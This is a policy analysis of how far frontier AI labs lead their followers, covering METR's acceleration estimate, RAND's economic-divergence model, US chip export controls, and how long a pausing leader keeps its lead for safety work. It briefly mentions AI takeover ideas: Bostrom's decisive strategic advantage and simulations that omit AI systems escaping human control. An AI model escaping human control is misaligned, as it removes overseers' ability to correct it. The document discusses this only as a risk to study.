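Doubling overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to add one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still adds one, better methods must add three units, triple what they added before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to √(labour × compute), so tripling it with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for the increase in labour is four- to ninefold. The easiest improvements also run out faster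 when research speeds up, so Cotra estimates that researchers now need help that multiplies their labour about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally estimate that they get about twelvefold.

Anthropic reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, concludes from this that Anthropic's researchers have sped up more than twofold. Others at METR disagree. A company can write far more code to test ideas without finding good ideas more often.

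Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a similar formula:

research output ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, tripling output takes about seven times as much labour. If labour and compute rise together, it takes only three times as much of each. In that case, AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR's confidence about training compute does not answer Tadepalli's argument, which is about the compute used to run experiments. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute partly from Anthropic's incentives.

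This disagreement matters because followers with access to good models could get some of the same help with their research, but followers that can't buy more chips couldn't match a speed-up that came from more experiments.

METR also measured the pace of one lab, not its distance from any follower. If followers have sped up just as much, the lead may not be self-reinforcing, even if the capability ratio has grown. The longer lags that some analysts reported in autumn 2026 would fit a self-reinforcing lead, but tighter chip controls or the crackdown on distillation would explain them equally well.

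### RAND's "decisive economic advantage"

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, examines whether a lead in AI could become a permanent economic lead. It models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any work that people can do. A decisive economic advantage is a state in which the leader's advantages keep growing on their own until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

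Sytsma tracks three gaps, each of them a logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. The technology gap measures how good each bloc's AI is, the deployment gap how widely each uses it, and the hardware gap how much computing infrastructure each has. After any head start has ended, and with enough hardware for both blocs, the gaps change as follows:

change in technology gap = a × technology gap + β × deployment gap

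change in deployment gap = b × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

change in hardware gap = h × hardware gap + μ × income gap

β (beta) is how much AI improves through use, ρ (rho) is how much better AI increases use, and μ (mu) is how much of a higher income goes into hardware. Each of a, b and h shows whether a gap shrinks or grows when left alone, so a plays the part of s − d in the simpler formula. When deployment outruns hardware, a penalty pulls it back. If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap.

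If a is positive, the leader's better AI improves itself faster than the follower can learn from it, and the lead grows without limit. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

The leader can pull away even when a is negative, meaning the technology gap would close on its own. With plentiful hardware, this requires β × ρ > a × b. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so a × b is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the gap doubles about once a year, because wider use improves the technology, which in turn widens use.

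When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on infrastructure. The condition for a growing lead becomes β × μ > a × (h + μ). With a and h at −0.2, β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows, doubling in about four and a half years. Scarce hardware slows the leader at first but later protects its lead, because the follower can't afford to build as much.

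Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, drawing the parameters evenly from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about 51 percent of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which takes a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year. In another 28 percent, the gap was growing but had not reached that level, and in 21 percent, the two tended back towards parity. A longer head start made the divergence more severe but hardly changed how often it happened.

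The headline figure depends heavily on the range chosen for a. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 simulations, or five in eight, assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. These produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the remaining 1,500 or so simulations, more than half tended back to parity and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap, almost all through investment in hardware.

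The upper limit of 0.50 is itself a rough calculation. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would survive diffusion:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

No data support the figure of a quarter, and the value of a is proportional to it. Labs also learn from each other faster than Sytsma's blocs do. A technology gap takes about 21 months to halve in the base case for labs, compared with 28 months at the fastest diffusion in the simulations.

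Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest package, which held back both the leader's technology and its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 12 percent of the cases with an intelligence explosion and 93 percent of those without. Weaker action often worked better than strong action if it came earlier. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without.

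These gaps grow without limit partly because the equations are linear. Sytsma acknowledges that if the follower caught up faster the further behind it was, as in Nelson and Phelps's model, some of the gaps would become very large but stay finite. The simulations also leave out allies, political responses and the possibility that AI systems escape human control.

### Can a few months be decisive?

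Some writers on AI worry that a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Many people expect such a lead only if AI improves very suddenly. They argue that in a gradual transition, many projects would be almost as advanced as the leader. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes their further argument that weaker projects would form coalitions against the leader.

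Kokotajlo argues that a gradual transition does not remove the danger. In the past, a technological lead of about 30 years has been enough for one country to dominate others. If AI makes technology advance 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years is enough, or 0.3 years at 100 times as fast. The leader could keep its lead by hoarding its innovations instead of selling them.

The best follower labs trail by five to eight months, which is within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. But his argument fails if leaks speed up as much as innovation does. In the logistic base case, if the leader's growth, the follower's own research and the diffusion rate all rose tenfold, the capability ratio would stay at 3.75 and the lag would shrink from seven months to three weeks. If the lag stayed at seven months while the leader grew ten times as fast, the ratio would exceed 500,000. The outcome therefore depends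 on how fast ideas, people and model outputs move between labs during the transition. Kokotajlo accepts that a tenfold rise in the rate of leaks would defeat the argument, and later wrote that one of its key steps was importantly flawed.

The historical comparison also has weaknesses. An army with weapons 30 years ahead of its enemies' would still need suppliers of fuel and spare parts. A leading AI lab similarly depends on chip makers, electricity companies and its own government, any of which could stop it from using its lead. Technology as a whole has also not sped up tenfold. METR estimates a doubling in speed, and only for one company's AI models.

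### Why a follower may still keep up

Parker Whitfill has pointed out a gap in the argument that leads reinforce themselves. If OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a follower that can use GPT-8 could build GPT-9 with it without paying for any of the earlier steps. Each release would then give the follower the leader's latest research tool, and s would be close to zero.

How much leaders' models help followers do research depends on what the leaders sell. A leader can keep its best model for its own researchers, release a weaker or narrower one, or limit how much outsiders can use it. Even with the same model, a follower with less compute gets less help. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their own models as the public does. A follower with few chips would have to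 pay a competitor to run its AI researchers. Still, many followers can use the leaders' public models, and all of them can use open-weight models that are some months old. Their research tools improve too, even if they never get the newest ones. Whitfill's point weakens the case for an ever-growing lead most where leaders need customers' money and so have to release quickly.

In economic models of technology races, a follower may also try harder than the leader. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) shows how this can happen when nobody knows who will succeed or when. Suppose the leader earns 10 a year from its current product and a new one would earn 15. The leader gains only 5 a year by inventing it, since the new product replaces the old one, while a newcomer gains 15 and so spends more on research. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery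 had reached the opposite result by assuming that the invention goes to the highest bidder. The leader then outbids the newcomer, because it gains more by keeping the market to itself than the newcomer would gain by sharing it.

Josh Lerner tested the idea on disk drive makers in a 1997 paper, *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*. The firms competed on storage capacity, and those that trailed the leader were more likely to improve their drives. AI labs may fit this pattern less well. Several frontier labs compete closely, so a lab that held back a better model to protect its old one would soon lose customers to a rival. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* also found no sign that developers released better models when their strongest rival was further ahead. In many economic models of races, firms that fall far enough behind stop competing, as 01.AI did.

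Followers can overtake leaders when a new technology makes old experience worthless. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon proposed this in 1993, in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, to explain why the leading country changes from time to time. A leader has long practice with the old technology and pays high wages. The new technology starts out worse than the old one in experienced hands, so the leader has no reason to switch. The follower has little experience to lose and pays lower wages. An illustration:

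| | Wage | Output per worker, old method | Output per worker, new method at first | Cost per unit, old | Cost per unit, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Follower | 50 | 40 | 60 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The leader keeps the old method and the follower adopts the new one, and each decision is sensible for the country that makes it. If practice later raises the new method's output to 200 per worker, the follower gains that experience first and takes the lead.

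Something similar happened when OpenAI overtook Google with a design that Google's own researchers had invented. But OpenAI was already among the leaders when it introduced the next big change, reasoning models. A lab can try a new approach on a small scale while keeping the old one, which is harder for a country with one set of wages. Chips also keep most of their value when methods change, so a leader whose advantage is compute loses less from a new method than one whose advantage is know-how. A follower would have the best chance of leapfrogging if the new approach needed far less compute, or chips that the leader had not bought. But a leader whose models can do research may find even that kind of approach first, because it can run many experiments on unfamiliar methods at once.

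## What compute controls can and cannot do

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips away from Chinese companies. Compute controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips or renting access to them, make one of a follower's inputs scarce but do not restrict most of its other ways of catching up.

### What a chip limit changes in the model

In the logistic model, a follower grows through its own research, g, and by learning from the leader at the diffusion rate, c. Here g covers all growth that does not depend on the leader, including growth in the follower's stock of chips. A chip limit lowers g because it leaves the follower fewer chips for its main training runs and for the experiments that produce better methods. It can also lower c, since a lab needs experiments to find out whether a rival's idea works on a large model. But it does not stop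 the follower from reading papers, hiring a rival's researchers or buying a rival model's answers.

The base case, which is an illustration and not an estimate, shows how large the effect could be. The leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year (λ = 2.30), g is 1.2 and c is 1.5, so the follower trails by about 7 months. If controls cut g to 0.9:

T/A = 1.5 ÷ (0.9 + 1.5 − 2.30) = 15

lag = ln(15) ÷ 2.30 = 1.18 years, or about 14 months

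If compute controls cut g to 0.7, g + c is 2.2, below the leader's growth rate, and the gap between leader and follower grows without limit.

Controls could have this effect without reducing the follower's stock of chips. Suppose the stock has been doubling every year, which contributes 0.69 (ln 2) to the follower's g. If the stock grows only 1.5-fold a year instead, g falls to about 0.9, and if it grows 1.2-fold, g falls to about 0.7.

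The lag responds slowly, however:

| Own research (g) | Lag after 1 year | Lag after 2 years | Lag after 5 years | Final lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (no controls) | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 0.9 | 8.2 months | 9.2 months | 11.0 months | 14 months |
| 0.7 | 9.1 months | 10.8 months | 14.4 months | grows without limit |

Two years after the cut, the lags of a follower that will eventually settle and one that never will differ by only 1.6 months. Two benchmark indices differ by more than that, so measuring the lag would not distinguish the two cases for years. The outcome is also sensitive to c. With g at 0.9, a 7 percent fall in c is enough to put the follower below the threshold.

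American compute controls apply to only some followers. Meta can buy as many chips as it can pay for, and in August 2026 it was as far behind the frontier as DeepSeek. Limiting Chinese labs therefore cannot make the frontier's lead over its nearest follower longer than its lead over the best Western follower.

### Why the lag stayed short despite the compute gap

Chinese labs already have far fewer chips than the leaders. Epoch AI found that Anthropic had a tenfold advantage in compute spending over MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, and that OpenAI's advantage was even larger. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in Fortune, cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's compute at 74 percent.

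If both sides had equally good methods and their effective compute grew tenfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute would mean a lag of 12 months. The best followers trail by five to eight months, which corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only 2.6- to 4.6-fold, so something else makes up the remaining factor of two to four.

Distillation could make up for most of that gap by itself if it reduces the compute needed several-fold, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates. Spending figures also overstate the gap in training compute, because Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers and MiniMax and Z.ai are not the richest Chinese developers. Epoch AI's data show that the gap in compute between the largest American and Chinese training runs has grown, though not dramatically. The largest runs don't always produce the best models, and Ho suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and ByteDance's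 Doubao Pro are inefficient for their size.

Chinese labs also had more chips than the controls were supposed to allow. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in the development of Kimi K3. The labs were also helped by timing, because the controls took hold just before reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models raised efficiency much more than most inventions do, and followers copied them within months.

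A constant ratio of compute gives a constant lag, so controls lengthen the lag only if they make that ratio grow. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of the controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. He is much less sure about the period after that.

### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, tightened them a year later. The new rules also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

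In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it later loosened older export controls. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

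Throughout this period, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia could still rent time on chips there. The Commerce Department filed a rule to stop this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to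 use foreign manufacturers, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Data centres that operate as a single system count as one.

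Below that threshold, a lab can still train a model on the scale of early 2025 or run a steady programme of experiments, but it cannot do a frontier training run. At a third of their top speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need about six months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. A lab could also rent smaller amounts of compute in several unconnected data centres, which would suit experiments better than a main training run.

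### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November, gives the first inside account of how Chinese labs expect to cope. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One person familiar with the model partly blamed the delay on leading labs' stronger safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push a planned year-end release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can explain little of the original delay because it took effect only on 19 November.

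Moonshot's problem is more directly about chips, because it rents compute abroad to train its models. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas access. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, adds that this would push Kimi K4 to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

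A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot's models are five months behind the frontier at release, as Kimi K3 was. If the company releases a model every six months, its lag grows from 5 to 11 months between releases and averages 8. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows from 5 to 17 months and averages 11. The lag of the best Chinese model would increase less, because other Chinese labs release models in between.

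These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access. The rule is less strict, because it allows rentals below the threshold and the bureau will review licence applications case by case. Raschka measured Moonshot's lag on 3 December at 93 days, which shows no effect yet, but two weeks would be far too soon to see one.

Washington has since tightened its controls further. On 23 November the Commerce Department restricted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian firms. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a Global Times article, describes a halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 generation to China and cites a CNBC report that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen through 2027. China's Ministry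 of Commerce said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the remote-access rule.

Congress may go further. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 5 December, expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of the Dutch company ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which China still needs to make its own advanced chips.

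### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

The fullest argument for going further comes from Anthropic, itself a frontier lab. *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that Chinese labs have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but have stayed close only by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed off both.

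Anthropic doubts that Chinese chipmakers could fill the gap. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese manufacturers lack the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also expects the advantage to compound, since a lab with more compute can run more experiments and use its own models to do more of the research. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

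In the logistic model, a 12-month lead by 2028 looks hard to get. If controls cut only the follower's own research, g would have to fall from 1.2 to 0.95 for the lag to eventually reach 12 months, and the lag would still be under 9 months after two years. If g fell to 0.7 and c fell from 1.5 to 1.1 at the same time, the lag would reach about 14 months in two years. So Anthropic's figure is plausible only if the United States soon imposes tight restrictions on both chips and distillation. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because the Chinese labs compete with it for customers.

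### Would domestic chips cancel the gain?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to do without American chips and waste the chance to keep Chinese developers dependent on them. Nvidia has a financial interest in this view, since it would make the sales.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, tests both positions. It compares the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. In the first scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and then shrinks. In the second, Washington strictly enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the gap from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. What happens by 2030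 depends on China's own chip production:

| Gap in compute in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 17-fold | 5-fold |

These ratios translate roughly into months of lag if methods are equally good and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Strict enforcement then adds about six months (12 × log₁₀(17/5)) to the lag in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, and under three months if it grows fast.

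That comparison assumes that Chinese production doesn't depend on American policy, which Huang disputes. If strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow fast, the gap in 2030 is 5-fold either way, so the controls have gained nothing by then. They would still have widened the gap in 2027 from 7-fold to 12-fold, which is worth nearly three months. Rhodium Group points out that the value of such a temporary gain depends on whether AI that builds its own successors would give a decisive lead to the first lab that has it. If it would, an advantage in 2027 could matter more than parity in 2030.

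The evidence that controls drive Chinese chip production is mixed. Beijing launched its main programmes for domestic chips years before the first controls, as Anthropic notes, so it would probably have pursued them anyway. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy those chips. One analyst in Tao's article expects that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch to domestic chips, and another says that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already do much of the work of answering users. Using them for that work frees imported chips for research. Even so, a third analyst says that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for quite some time and that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, even though the article appeared in a state newspaper, which has reason to play down the controls.

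Rhodium Group expects Washington to follow neither scenario fully, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. A half-enforced policy could be worse than either, because it would give Chinese firms a reason to build their own chips without depriving them of American ones.

### Smuggling, rented chips and forced efficiency

Nobody outside the companies involved knows how many restricted chips have reached Chinese users. McGuire, citing the New York Times, reports that Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singapore company in November 2023, three weeks after the rules began to cover Chinese firms everywhere. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence, because on paper it was not Chinese. Huang told senators on 3 December that he had not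 known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he did not say how many it had received. McGuire also notes that the rules still do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

The record of the controls is hard to judge because, for most of the four years they have been in place, Chinese labs could rent the same chips abroad or get them through intermediaries. Critics say the labs have kept up despite the controls, but their short lag shows only that leaky controls did not stop them. Strict controls have not been tried, so Anthropic's claim that they would work is also untested.

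Supporters of the efficiency argument expect a shortage of compute to make followers more inventive. Osmonbekov quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who says that Chinese labs, having less compute, found ways to reduce the computation needed for attention by an order of magnitude. Attention is the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others. Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, found that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of its clients' engineering tasks reasonably well, at a fifth of the price of American models.

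Anthropic replies that better methods multiply the effect of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them also takes compute. In the catch-up model, the follower's methods would have to improve about 35 percent more each year than they otherwise would (e^0.3 = 1.35) to make up for a fall in g from 1.2 to 0.9. The follower would also have to keep these improvements from the leader, but followers such as DeepSeek publish many of their methods. Even a published method, such as a form of attention that needs less compute, helps a lab with few chips serve more customers, which may be why the strongest evidence for forced efficiency concerns price.

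### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skilled workers

Britain once tried to protect a technological lead with even broader controls. From 1718, Parliament forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad, and by the 1780s it had also banned exports of textile machinery and many iron-working tools. It lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last bans on exporting machinery in 1843. The historian David Jeremy concluded in *Damming the Flood* (1977) that these laws did little to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving.

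Skilled workers were the weak point in Britain's controls on textile technology. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, hid his trade from the authorities and sailed for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt Richard Arkwright's spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island, almost 20 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, started building spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his son later ran one of the largest engineering works in Europe.

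An emigrant who understood the spinning frame could build one from wood and iron, but an engineer who knows exactly how an H200 works still cannot make one without lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and a factory that few companies in the world can build. The British failure is therefore weak evidence against controls on chips. It is much stronger evidence that a government could not keep training methods at home, because people can take that knowledge abroad, as Slater did. The United States does not try to stop AI researchers from emigrating, and a ban would be hard to enforce when colleagues can exchange ideas without leaving home. Chips are also harder to control than spinning frames in one respect, because customers on another continent can use them remotely.

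Manchester's cotton manufacturers defended Britain's ban on exporting machines, which kept their tools from foreign rivals. Machine makers wanted the sales and argued that the ban was creating foreign competitors for them. Anthropic and Nvidia have split in a similar way over chip controls, with Anthropic supporting them and Nvidia opposing them. Foreign machine industries did grow up under the British ban, but they might have grown without it, and nobody knows how much later Slater's mill or Cockerill's workshop would have opened under stricter enforcement.

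A control that fails to stop a follower can still matter if the follower is close behind. A rule that delays the best Chinese lab by six months would roughly double its lag, whereas a law that delayed American cotton spinning by a year would have made hardly any difference to a British lead of almost two decades.

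## How much time a lead buys for safety work

Supporters of compute controls want a longer lead partly because it could leave more time for regulation and safety work. Anthropic expects a large lead to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. If Chinese labs caught up, it argues, companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A leading lab could also slow down and move researchers and chips into safety work. Its safety lead is the time it can spend this way before a rival overtakes it.

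Several proposals in 2026 called for slowing frontier AI development or shifting resources toward safety work. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, suggests rules that the US government could impose on American labs, including a temporary pause and a requirement to use at least 70 percent of compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety. IFP, an American think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move resources from automated AI research into safety work or useful applications once that research passes a danger threshold.

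### Why a stopped leader stays ahead for longer than its lag

A lab with a six-month lead can often pause for more than six months before a follower catches up, because a follower that learns from the leader has less left to learn as it gets closer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, showed this in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

Gan puts capability on an index and calls the difference between leader and follower G. The follower's progress each month is:

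follower's progress = a + δ × G

Here a is the follower's own research and δ (delta) is the diffusion rate. When the leader stops, G shrinks, and the learning term shrinks with it. The follower's speed falls from a + δG₀ at the moment of the stop to a when it draws level. Since it falls at the rate δ:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

So u is the follower's learning divided by its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives:

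catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Suppose that the lag is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12. The ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9, so learning supplies 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or 80 percent, of the follower's progress. If the gap starts at 100 points, the follower closes it like this:

| Months after the leader stops | Gap in points | Monthly progress from learning | Monthly progress from own research |
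|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

If the leader had kept going, the follower would have covered the same 100 points in six months, because the gap would have stayed constant and so would the follower's rate of learning. Once the leader stops, the last 12 points alone take three months.

At the other extreme, a follower that learns nothing from the leader has u = 0, and the ratio is 1. It keeps its full speed after the stop, so a six-month lag gives the leader exactly six months. The next table shows the cases in between for the same lag.

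| Share of the follower's progress that comes from learning | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 |
| 25% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 8.3 |
| 80% | 12.1 |
| 90% | 15.4 |

The logistic base case from earlier sections gives a similar answer. In that case, learning supplies 48 percent of the follower's growth and the lag is 6.9 months. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in a little under 9 months.

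Holding back a follower lengthens the safety lead only moderately. With a 6-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either the follower's own research or its diffusion rate by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months. In Gan's full simulation, which allows for growing compute, cutting the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving its diffusion rate lengthens it to 14.9.

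### Which numbers are assumptions

The formulas follow from Gan's equation for the follower. The number of months depends on inputs that nobody has measured.

| Figure | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 6 months | Middle of the AI Futures Project's range of 4 to 8 months |
| Catch-up time at the start | 12 months | The AI Futures Project's estimate |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
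| Effect of more research compute | Four times the compute doubles the pace | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the follower's progress from learning | About 80 percent | Inferred from the lag and the catch-up time |

The AI Futures Project estimated that China would take roughly a year to catch up because it believed that much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The 80 percent figure quantifies that belief, so it can't confirm the estimate it was derived from. It is also sensitive to the lag. With a catch-up time of 12 months, learning must supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lag is 4 months, and 58 percent if it is 8 months.

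The lags measured in 2026, about five to eight months for the best follower, support the first row of the table. No comparable measurement exists for the second, because it would require all the frontier labs to stop for months while followers carried on. If only one stopped, the followers would learn from the others.

The formula also assumes that learning slows smoothly as the gap closes. A follower that stole the leader's model weights would close the gap at once, ending the safety lead. The AI Futures Project therefore wants labs to improve their security quickly while they pace development. It argues that this could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous capability levels than racing ahead with poor security would.

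### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down can keep its lead indefinitely if it still moves fast enough. Suppose that it advances at a steady speed ν (nu). The gap then settles at:

(ν − a) ÷ δ

The follower eventually overtakes the leader if ν is smaller than a. Otherwise it never does, because once it has drawn level it has nothing left to learn from the leader, and its own research is no faster. In the example above, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's original speed, so the leader could slow to about that speed without being overtaken.

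Slowing down still reduces the safety lead. If the leader in the example halves its speed, the gap shrinks from 100 points towards 37, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 6.8. If it slows to a quarter of its original speed, the catch-up time falls to about a month and a half. The slower leader has more time at every level of capability, but it could no longer stop for long in an emergency without being caught.

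In Gan's calibration, a leader that normally puts 50 percent of its compute into research can cut that share to 0.86 percent without ever losing the lead. This threshold is so low because, at the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full pace, and because a leader that cuts its research compute to a quarter still progresses at half its full pace. If learning supplied 41 percent of the follower's progress instead of 81 percent, the threshold would be about 9 percent, and with no learning it would be 25 percent.

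In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from chips alone. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. This works only while the compute advantage lasts, and Parrack calls the lead in models illusory if China can steal or distil them.

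Some safety measures need hardly any lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates, short of a pause, would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent.

### What the time is worth

A lead helps safety only if research done during it makes later models less dangerous. Gan assumes that safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability. A year of research at the normal 5 percent of compute cuts that danger to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. A lab that stops capability research and moves all that compute into safety builds up safety knowledge only 2.2 times as fast, because extra compute has diminishing returns.

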